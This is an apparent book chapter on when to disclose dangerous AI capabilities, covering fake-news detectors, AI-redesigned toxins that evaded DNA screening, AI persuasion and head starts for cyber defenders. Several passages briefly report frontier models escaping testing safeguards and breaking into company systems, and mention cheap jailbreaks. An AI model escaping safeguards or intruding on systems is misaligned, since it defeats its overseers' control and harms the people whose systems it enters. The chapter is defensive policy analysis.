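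Some security specialists doubted the companies' motives. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* quotes Hutchins, who called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." Others suggested that the attention OpenAI received had given Anthropic an opening to talk about its own mistakes. The White House was also about to finish a voluntary framework for advanced models, which gave both companies a reason to appear candid. If companies benefit from the publicity when they admit what their models can do, the workshop's worry about companies that prefer not to look for flaws may be too pessimistic for dramatic incidents like these. The worry may still apply to a jailbreak or a biased hiring tool, which makes the developer look careless without making its model look powerful.

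## Dangerous capabilities that no one can patch

Anthropic could respond to the break-ins of 2026 by cutting its test machines off from the internet, but it could not remove Claude's ability to break into a company without also making the model worse at security work. People who misuse an ability like this exploit weaknesses in their victims' bodies, institutions or computer systems. Publishing what the model can do therefore protects people only if someone can strengthen those targets.

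### Who gains from a published result

Shevlane and Dafoe list factors for judging whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the ordinary benefits of open science, so research that helps attackers more may still be worth publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. They think the common argument that another team will soon publish the same result should not count, because every team could make it. A researcher should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

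Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some never read research, and others lack the money, equipment or skill that a paper's methods require. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who falls into this zone depends on what the researchers release. An idea helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it. Working code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who could not afford to train one. Easy-to-use attack tools, which Schneier thought it irresponsible to distribute, help people with almost no skill.

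Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders. If a technology has one obvious misuse, an alarm adds little, because the defenders have already thought of it. If it has many hidden weaknesses, news of one is valuable. They then add three factors that apply only to defense:

- **Effort.** How many more people will look for a solution after reading the publication?
- **A solution.** A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. An attack may be easy to detect, or so powerful that it overwhelms any defense.
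- **The cost of spreading it.** The owner of a website can correct it for every visitor at once. Other solutions need thousands of people to act separately.

One example is a 2003 paper on door locks. Many offices and apartment buildings have a master key that opens every door, and the paper showed how to work out the master key from any ordinary one. Its author, who came from computer security, said that no simple measure would fully prevent this short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the habits of computer security, where repairs are cheap, but fixing this flaw would require each building's owner to replace the locks.

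Nuclear research is their extreme case. If scientists had published uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but no better able to protect their own.

### Why software is a poor guide

Shevlane and Dafoe think that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers because every factor favors defense. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers may well have found the flaw themselves, since finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

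This description is too favorable to software. PHP was repaired slowly, and most of the flaws that Herr and colleagues counted were found only once. The contrast with AI is therefore smaller than Shevlane and Dafoe suggest, but it remains, because somebody could write the repair that PHP's users were waiting for.

AI systems can imitate human activities such as speaking, writing and playing poker, so those who misuse them often exploit the way people deal with one another. Criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognizing people by their voices. That habit is useful, and no one can remove it with an update. Warning the public about fake text is not a complete fix either, because people who heed the warning may also stop believing true reports.

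Shevlane and Dafoe see two obstacles to the software that some researchers hope will detect AI-generated speech or text. Attackers can train their systems against a detector until it no longer detects their output. Even a detector that works may be impractical. To catch fake voices, a telephone company would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag ordinary conversations.

They also doubt that defenders need publication as much as attackers do. A government that spreads propaganda may employ good AI researchers, but many other attackers do not. The defenders are often companies like Facebook, which have the staff to make the same discovery themselves. This argument is strongest when one rich platform does most of the defending, and weaker when the defenders are small firms that have never thought about the attack.

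They tentatively conclude that publication in AI will make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in software. They do not propose secrecy as a general rule, and think the balance will vary between kinds of AI research.

### Swire's two clichés

The legal scholar Peter Swire had already asked why different fields give opposite advice about disclosure. An announcement of his work, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), contrasted the computer expert's saying that there is no security through obscurity with the military's "loose lips sink ships". Both sayings can be right because they rest on different assumptions. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Swire argued that disclosure helps when secrecy would not last and when defenders learn from outsiders and improve their systems. Software often meets both conditions, but an army that has laid a minefield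 meets neither, since it can hide the mines' positions and has little to learn from publishing them.

According to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004), Swire's model also includes how much an attacker learns from each attack, though it rates its variables "high" or "low" rather than with numbers. How much an attacker learns explains much of the difference between the two sayings. Someone with a copy of a program can attack it thousands of times at home and learn something each time, so secrets about it do not last, whereas someone walking into a minefield gets few chances to learn about it.

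Swire concluded that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security, only differences in these conditions. The security specialist Dave Aitel objected that the two are completely disparate, because people notice when somebody steals a chair but may not notice when somebody breaks into their computer. Whether defenders notice attacks could also be one more condition in a model like Swire's, since defenders who cannot see attacks are more likely to need outsiders to tell them about a weakness.

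### The case for releasing Grover

Grover, the University of Washington's fake news generator, is the best worked example for supporters of openness. Given a headline, it writes an article to match. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), people rated the trustworthiness of articles from propaganda sites on a scale up to 3. The originals scored 2.19, and Grover's rewrites scored 2.42.

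In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for releasing the model. He argued that it was too weak to do much damage, since a propagandist would still need many people to steer it. He also thought anyone serious could copy it, because the largest version cost only about $35,000 to train. Finally, researchers needed the model itself to build defenses. The team published the code and the smaller models, but at first gave the largest only to research teams that applied, more than 30 of them. Zellers disliked having to check each applicant under rules his own team had made up.

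The third reason rests on an experiment in which Zellers and colleagues trained several programs to tell Grover's articles from human ones. Grover itself was the most accurate, at 92%, and the next best program reached 73%. The table shows how often versions of Grover were right when the detector and the writer differed in size. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Detector | Articles by the small model | Articles by the medium model | Articles by the large model |
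|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124 million parameters) | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| Medium (355 million) | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| Large (1.5 billion) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |

A detector works well against models its own size or smaller, but less well against larger ones. Zellers expected serious propagandists to train models larger than Grover, which are the models Grover protects people from least.

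Another of the team's experiments supports release. It tested how well defenders could detect articles from a new, stronger model after collecting only 16 to 256 of them. A detector trained on those articles alone did about as well as guessing, but adding articles from a weaker version of Grover to the training data raised accuracy to around 78%. Studying a weak model therefore prepared defenders for a stronger one, as exposure hardening predicts, although accuracy was still well short of the 92% the team reached with thousands of the stronger model's own articles.

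Even 92% accuracy would not be enough for a platform to act on automatically. Suppose that one article in 100 is machine-written and that the detector is right 92% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 articles, it flags 92 of the 100 machine-written ones and 792 of the 9,900 others, so people wrote about nine in ten of the articles it flags. Zellers and colleagues wanted humans to check the results because the detector might flag real news. It also looks for traces of machine writing rather than falsehood, so it would flag true reports written by software and miss false ones written by people.

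### Toxins that passed the screening

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. Cells use DNA as instructions for building proteins, and some proteins are poisons. Many of these companies therefore check each customer and screen each order with software that mostly looks for similarity to known toxins and pathogens.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that it kept its structure but its sequence no longer resembled the original. They produced thousands of versions of ricin on a computer, and nobody made any of the proteins. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested the versions, and the participants recall in a Microsoft Research podcast that the screening did not detect them.

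A White House biosecurity official described the result as the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. The term is loose, since no attacker had used the weakness, and Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* concedes that the analogy isn't perfect. But the team copied the procedures of computer security. It asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle zero-days and set up a group modeled on a computer emergency response team, the role CERT/CC was founded to fill. It reported the finding to the companies able to repair the software and kept it from the public.

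Jacob Beal, whose employer makes one of the screening tools, said the team told anyone who had the skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them." This is an example of Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor, that telling people about a weakness adds little danger if they could easily have found it themselves.

Wittmann says all the major screening platforms had a patch within one or two weeks. The team then checked whether the patch worked for more than ricin. It redesigned 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses, and produced more than 70,000 variants. Around July 2024 it notified the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. The full study appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

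### What the patches caught

According to the summary in *The Paraphrase Project*, on Eric Horvitz's website, the patches greatly improved detection of the variants more likely to work like the original protein. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reported average detection of 72% after the upgrades. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reported that the repaired software still missed "a small fraction of the variants." The two news reports probably count different sets of variants. Many of the variants would be unlikely to work as toxins, so a patch that ignores those can have a modest average detection rate and still catch most of the dangerous ones.

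The estimates of how likely each variant was to work were themselves computer predictions. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested such predictions in the laboratory with harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) find the results reassuring, because the design tools in that test may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and look different enough to escape the updated software.

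Wittmann and colleagues also tested four patched tools on a harder task, screening only parts of the redesigned sequences. Two did well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The team concludes that patched software is effective against the design tools now in wide use.

This disclosure went more smoothly than most in software, and Horvitz's team never needed to threaten publication. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors help explain why. The defenders had not known of the weakness, they were few enough to fit into one consortium, and their defense was software they could update. They also welcomed the report, as software vendors in the 1990s did not. James Diggans of Twist said that his first response was "gratitude and excitement".

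### Companies that do not screen

A patch to screening software protects nobody when a company doesn't screen its orders. Jason Gammack, who represents a DNA company, calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a provider that skips it may win the sale. The λ problem recurs here because the company pays for the screening, while the public would bear nearly all of the harm. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully.

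On 5 November 2026 the US government made screening compulsory for part of the market. 王 (2026) explains in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and orders. The rule takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force about four years after Horvitz and Wittmann found the weakness.

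Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, welcomed the policy but noted that it covers only scientists with federal funding. He hopes it will lead suppliers to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said it applies only in the United States and only to new DNA-making machines, not to the many already in laboratories. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close the gap, and Gammack supports a bill that would require all providers to screen.

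The publicity may have helped bring about the rule, which came amid growing worry that AI makes dangerous pathogens easier to produce. Other factors contributed too, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credits bipartisan national security concerns, industry support and several biosecurity incidents. Hopkins also suggests that suppliers abroad may adopt screening to sell to American customers, which would extend protection beyond the rule's reach.

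### Information that may be too dangerous to publish

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading knowledge, even when the knowledge is true. Horvitz's team had to decide whether its paper posed one. Wittmann says that this took between one and a half and nearly two years, far longer than the patch. Some of the experts the team consulted thought that researchers should never share such findings because an engineered epidemic could kill so many people. Others thought that nobody could build defenses without the findings.

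Shevlane and Dafoe's factors help show when each side is likely to be right. They draw on Gregory Lewis and colleagues' paper *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, which gives the prospect of an effective treatment as a possible reason to publish. If scientists can develop a treatment in reasonable time, learning of a threat gives them a reason to start. But some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine after decades of work. Publishing details that help someone make such a virus would help attackers and do very little for defenders.

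Esvelt's remarks on DNA screening suggest that the attackers who matter most here are people with the right training who work alone. He wants to make it harder for them to obtain material. They are skilled enough to use what others publish but probably not to discover it themselves.

Gronvall would put more resources into vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an epidemic was natural or deliberate. Hospitals can prepare without knowing how someone might make a particular pathogen. Where the best defenses are general like these, researchers can warn the public of a danger and withhold the method with little downside.

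But people can doubt warnings that come without evidence. The team's preprint of December 2024 left out much of the data, and peer reviewers at *Science* asked for some of the sensitive details. The published version restored many of them. Tessa Alexanian of the biosecurity nonprofit IBBIS said that scientists found the study more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity because it contained real data.

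The compromise was to publish the findings but restrict the data and code. Researchers can ask IBBIS for the altered sequences, the record of which ones the software caught, and the code, with stricter conditions for more dangerous material. Applicants state who they are and why they want the material, and IBBIS gives reasons when it rejects them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes an endowment that will pay for the system indefinitely, and provisions for releasing material once the risk has subsided. Researchers without a recognized institution may still find it harder to get access, and somebody has to judge each request. Zellers had complained about the burden of judging requests for Grover, but he had no organization to take it over.

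### Persuasion

Researchers including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute measured how persuasive AI systems are, a capability where it is much harder to say who the defender is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts chose their own topics, did research in advance, practiced for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive.

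The experts then received a tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. They still lost, and matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human response speed and message length. From this and other evidence, the researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came from producing more information faster.

Many of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors are unfavorable here. Publication probably adds little danger, since a political campaign can find the capability by testing commercial models itself, but it also gives defenders little to repair. People change their minds when they hear many relevant facts, and on the whole they should. Like recognizing voices, this habit is useful even though it is also a weakness. The models' persuasive ability would also help a doctor's office answer questions about vaccines.

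The result with the slowed-down AI suggests a countermeasure, in which a platform limits how quickly and how much an AI may write to users about politics. But the limit would apply only on that platform, and anyone running an open-weight model elsewhere could ignore it. Even an AI that is only as good as a coached expert can hold thousands of conversations at once, which no expert can do. The experiments also don't show how many voters would choose to talk with a campaign's chatbot, because they measured what happens once someone is in a text conversation.

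Publication may be more useful as a warning. Before these experiments, it was unclear whether AI could beat skilled, highly motivated people at persuasion. Election authorities that want rules for AI campaigning now have a better reason to write them. But rules take time, and people who have been talked into a view may not notice anything wrong, much as Aitel said of people whose computers have been hacked.

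### Four problems compared

| Problem | Who can fix it | How long a fix takes | Who remains exposed | Does the fix work against a stronger model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in software | The vendor | Usually weeks or months (71 days for PHP) | Owners who have not installed the patch | Yes, if the patch is complete |
| Redesigned toxins that pass DNA screening | Makers of screening software, and the DNA companies that use it | One or two weeks for the first patch, ten months for the wider project | The public, wherever a supplier does not screen | Probably less and less |
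| Published knowledge about a dangerous pathogen | Vaccine developers, hospitals and governments | Often years, and sometimes there is no vaccine | Everyone without the vaccine or treatment | Uncertain, since a vaccine for one pathogen may not work on another |
| Persuasive AI | Nobody alone; platforms, developers and election authorities each control a part | Unknown | Users of services without limits | Uncertain, since a better model might win even at human speed |

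The redesigned toxins are closest to the memory bug, although the design tools can still do what they did in 2023. The team repaired other people's software instead. A danger of this kind is manageable when the thing it threatens has an owner who can update it. Persuasion is furthest from the memory bug because the public's habits of thought have no owner who could update them.

### Why a patched bug stays patched

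A typical memory bug lets a program write more data into a space than the space can hold. The programmer fixes it by making the program check the length of the data first. A correct check blocks oversized data whether a student or the most capable AI model sends it, though a stronger model may still find a different bug or a mistake in the patch.

Screening software and detectors instead look for a sign that tends to distinguish harmful things from harmless ones, such as resemblance to a known toxin or the traces a model leaves in its writing. Because the sign is not what makes the thing harmful, a more capable tool can produce something equally harmful with less of the sign.

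A simple model shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose that screening software gives every order a score. Harmless orders average 0, harmful ones average *d*, and both vary around their average in the usual bell-shaped way with a standard deviation of 1. The company can afford to investigate 5% of harmless orders, so it flags every score above 1.64. It then catches this share of the harmful ones:

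share caught = Φ(d − 1.64)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-shaped variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

| Gap between harmful and harmless orders (*d*) | Harmful orders caught |
|---|---|
| 3 | 91% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 0 | 5% |

The software has not changed between the rows, and nobody has found a bug in it. Better design tools have made harmful orders look more like ordinary ones. The company could lower its threshold, but with a gap of 1 it would have to flag 64% of harmless orders to catch 91% of the harmful ones again. The numbers are invented, but Grover's detectors declined in the same way. The medium-sized detector was right 98.7% of the time about the small model's articles and 79.5% of the time about the large model's.

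Wittmann and colleagues expect the same to happen to DNA screening. They write that if AI tools learn to design working proteins with minimal similarity to natural ones, existing screening software "will be rendered ineffective." Current tools seem largely unable to do this. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* expects screening to help for many years while better protein design gradually undermines it. The longer-term solution would be software that predicts what a protein does, regardless of which proteins it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible and proposes starting with toxins as the easiest case. Such software should remain effective for longer as design tools improve, but Wittmann and colleagues say none is ready for use.

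Evidence about today's models can therefore be a poor guide to the threats a defense must withstand. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 said the model's text was too hard to control for use in propaganda, but within months another model, Grover, could generate articles to a user's specifications. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge the family of models likely to follow rather than the weaknesses of a single model.

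Defenders can keep up by updating their defenses as capabilities grow. Beal and Horvitz imagined screening software that receives regular patches in the background, as Windows does. Unlike most of Microsoft's patches, these would be necessary even if nobody made programming mistakes. Diggans wants a study like the one on redesigned toxins every six months. The design tools tested in the first study were already two years old when *Science* published it.

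## Early access for defenders when there is no patch

Makers of DNA screening software can keep updating it as design tools improve, if they learn what a new tool can do before many other people have it. Coordinated disclosure gives software vendors a similar head start. When nobody can patch a capability, the head start may be the only part of coordinated disclosure that still helps. Its value depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders can finish in that time.

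### Why a few developers get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a dangerous capability usually appears first at a few large companies. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that its developer spends on computation for training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. The cost of reaching any given performance falls, so more developers can reach it. The same budget also buys a better model, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead. By the time small companies and individuals can afford a capability, the leaders have a stronger one.

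Performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every six and a half months and cut it to a tenth in 22 months. GPT-3, an early language model, roughly fits this pattern. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

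Some dangerous tools take little computation to build. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did. A small laboratory could be the first to build a similar tool, and others could soon copy it, so defenders in biology may get little or no head start. A large developer can also end its own lead at once by publishing a model's parameters.

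### Adaptation buffers

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner drew on the same trend in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* to argue against trying to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing so by tracking advanced chips, guarding models' parameters and building in safeguards. Toner thinks governments can monitor the most expensive training runs because few companies can afford them. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level of skill, and training a model to reach it gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

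Toner proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads beyond the leading models. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help infrastructure companies rework their security, build the newest models into common defensive software, stockpile protective equipment, or fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

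Developers can make a buffer end later by keeping new models private for some months before anyone releases an open equivalent. Researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting a capability before it fully arrives. Toner thought this had already happened for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year earlier. Restrictions on AI become less practical as more companies develop it, and they block good uses along with bad ones, so Bernardi and colleagues want societies to also reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread. Toner is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with that problem.

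### Reporting a capability before release

Defenders can use a buffer only if somebody tells them it has begun. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a reporting system based loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, after interviewing 66 experts. A *dual-use capability*, as they use the term, is one that poses a serious risk to security or public health but may also help defenders. Examples are designing biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. A report would pass through four steps:

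1. A finder discovers the capability, ideally before release. The finder may be the developer, a testing company, a government evaluator or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government, which judges how serious it is.
3. The coordinator passes serious reports to a working group for that kind of danger. CISA, for example, would lead the group on cyberattacks.
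4. The members of the group check the finding and respond. A developer might tighten its security or delay a release, and DNA companies might improve their screening.

In their worked example, a company discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, and federal agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws in several industries. A year later a hostile country builds an equally capable model and attacks, with little effect.

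O'Brien and colleagues say that giving defenders early access works if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A coordinator can help keep the capability secret, but it can't decide when the defenders' head start ends. CERT/CC can agree to wait longer before publishing a software flaw, but an AI capability becomes available when another developer builds it.

The system would also need legal changes. Companies fear that officials will leak trade secrets, and many employees who might report a danger have signed nondisclosure agreements. A researcher may break the law by verifying a capability, for instance by making an illegal substance that a model has designed. No particular agency is responsible for some capabilities, such as deception. Several of the experts warned that small gains in capability could add up to a serious danger even if no single gain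 seemed worth reporting.

In 2024, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's new voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones. Officials may therefore learn when a buffer starts but have little control over when it ends.

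### How long the buffer lasts

The release of a comparable open-weight model is a reasonable marker for the end of a buffer, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

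General ability is only a rough guide to hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skill directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, using two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

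AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so closed models' lead in hacking had shrunk. AISI gives less weight to the network test, which draws on fewer examples. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, near the top of AISI's newer range. The two organizations use different tests, so this does not show that the gap grew again after July.

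The true gap could be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, points out that Epoch AI's index tests models in simple setups, without the coding tools they trained with. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would make its measured gap too large.

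A lag measured on past models may not hold for the latest ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match them. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyberattacks at its release but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model.

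Defenders can also have more or less time than the lag. The first Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview in March, before Anthropic announced it. But attackers don't have to wait for an open model if they can jailbreak a poorly protected closed one, and FAR.AI's price list suggests that some closed models are very cheap to jailbreak.

### What defenders can finish in 120 to 210 days

Four to seven months is about 120 to 210 days. Software repairs and updates to DNA screening have taken anywhere from a week to most of a year. Vaccines and laws take longer. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024.

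| Defense | Time needed | Within 120 days? | Within 210 days? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update to DNA screening software | 7 to 14 days | Yes | Yes | Wittmann |
| Fix for a flaw reported to Chrome from outside | 36 to 45 days (median) | Yes | Yes | Lbath and colleagues |
| PHP patch of October 2026 | 71 days | Yes | Yes | @IT |
| Fix in the Zero Day Initiative's program | 96 to 119 days (median) | Just | Yes | Lbath and colleagues |
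| Desktop patch reaching 90% of a company's machines | Can exceed 180 days | Not always | Not always | Kotzias and colleagues |
| US rule on DNA screening, from announcement to full effect | 340 days | No | No | 王 |
| First COVID-19 vaccine, from genome to authorization | About 335 days | No | No | Food and Drug Administration |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | About 1,200 days | No | No | European Commission |

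The defenses that fit within the buffer are repairs that maintainers make to their software, and installing those repairs can use up the time that remains. If a patch takes 71 days to write and another 180 to reach most of a company's machines, the total is 251 days, longer than the highest estimate of the lag.

Vendors can be faster in an emergency. Mosk cites Jibunoh and colleagues, who found that a flaw attackers are already using stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 days after someone detects the attack. But the table makes software look easier to defend than it is, because it gives the time to repair a single known flaw. A model with a new hacking ability exposes many flaws at once, and defenders first have to find them.

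Work on a defense that takes longer than the buffer has to begin before the capability appears. If developing a vaccine takes 335 days and the buffer is between 120 and 210 days, the work has to start 125 to 215 days before the first model with the capability. A law that takes 1,200 days has to start about 1,000 days before. Toner's second way of lengthening a buffer, better forecasting, therefore matters most for vaccines and laws. But forecasting is difficult. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier, and Mosk notes that Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking.

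General preparedness of the kind Gronvall favors avoids some of this difficulty, because nobody has to predict the exact capability.

### Access in tiers

If defenders can use the leading models during the buffer, they can prepare for an attack and also search their own systems with the same skill that attackers will later have. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic combined Project Glasswing with an older program that had let vetted security teams use weaker models with reduced safeguards. CNA describes three tiers in the new Cyber Verification Program.

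| Tier | Work it covers | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Work such as responding to break-ins and analyzing malicious software | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
| Red Team | Authorized attempts to break into systems, as well as the work above | Organizations only |
| Specialized | Tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, with the fewest restrictions | A small group of organizations, including the existing Glasswing members |

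Every tier includes the same models, including Mythos 5.1, so the tiers differ in what Anthropic lets members do with them. OpenAI's trusted access for cyber defenders works similarly. According to Mosk, the public versions of OpenAI's strongest models restrict high-risk security work, and the company offers less restricted versions only to security professionals it has vetted.

An embargo on a software flaw ends for everyone at the same time, but a company can keep tiers like these in place for as long as it controls the best model. It can also watch how members use the model and cut off anyone who abuses it, which it can't do with the parameters of an open model.

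### Who chooses the defenders, and who is left out

In a software embargo, the maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early, and their own product is at stake. When defenders get early access to an AI model, the company selling it decides who is included. Anthropic chose Glasswing's twelve launch partners, all based in the United States, and its choice affects competition as well as security. The partners included Amazon and Google, which are also investors in Anthropic.

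The partners were a sensible choice for protecting many people quickly, since they make much of the software that other companies depend on. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. It now vets members of the Specialized tier together with the US government, so Anthropic no longer judges them alone, but the government has its own interests. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a coordinator that no single party could unduly influence, and a coordinator inside one country's government would struggle to persuade foreign companies that it met that standard.

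The exclusions follow political borders more than need. Anthropic does not serve companies controlled from China or Russia, which shuts out Huawei, Lenovo and the Russian security company Kaspersky. People outside those countries also use these companies' products, and flaws in them stay unfixed for longer if the companies search with weaker tools. Giving the tool to a Chinese company could put it in the hands of the state's hackers. That is a real danger, but excluding these companies makes some users less safe in order to protect others.

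Independent researchers had no access at first either. The Defense tier is now open to those with a record of reporting flaws, which still leaves out newcomers. It also does little for a small hospital that has nobody to run the model. Such organizations depend on their suppliers to find and fix flaws, and on somebody installing the patches.

Open-weight models are an alternative for people who can't get through the vetting. A defender can run one without anyone's permission and without sending data to the developer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both may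 be right, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers and most hospitals do not have many. Its experience is therefore little evidence of how much open models would help less capable defenders.

### Leaks

The PHP embargo failed even though only a limited group knew about the flaws, so a plan to share dangerous information with hundreds of organizations could easily fail too. But a leak about an AI capability does less damage than a leak about a software bug. Attackers who know where a bug is can write an exploit, while someone who learns that a company's model is good at hacking still doesn't have such a model, though the news may encourage other developers to build one.

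A leak of the model itself would be more damaging. A thief who copied its parameters would have the capability at once, with no safeguards, and the buffer would end. Giving early access through the developer's servers avoids handing out copies and lets the company limit what each member can do. It can't rule out a dishonest employee at a member organization, and each additional member makes one more likely.

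Using the model also gives defenders new flaws to keep secret. The Glasswing partners found far more flaws than they had published, and each unpublished flaw is as sensitive as any other under embargo. Publishing the code for a fix can also reveal the flaw before users receive the fix. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from repaired code that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A project can reduce this risk by shipping a fix on the day its code becomes public, although some will find that hard to do while developing in the open.

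### Buffers that end too soon

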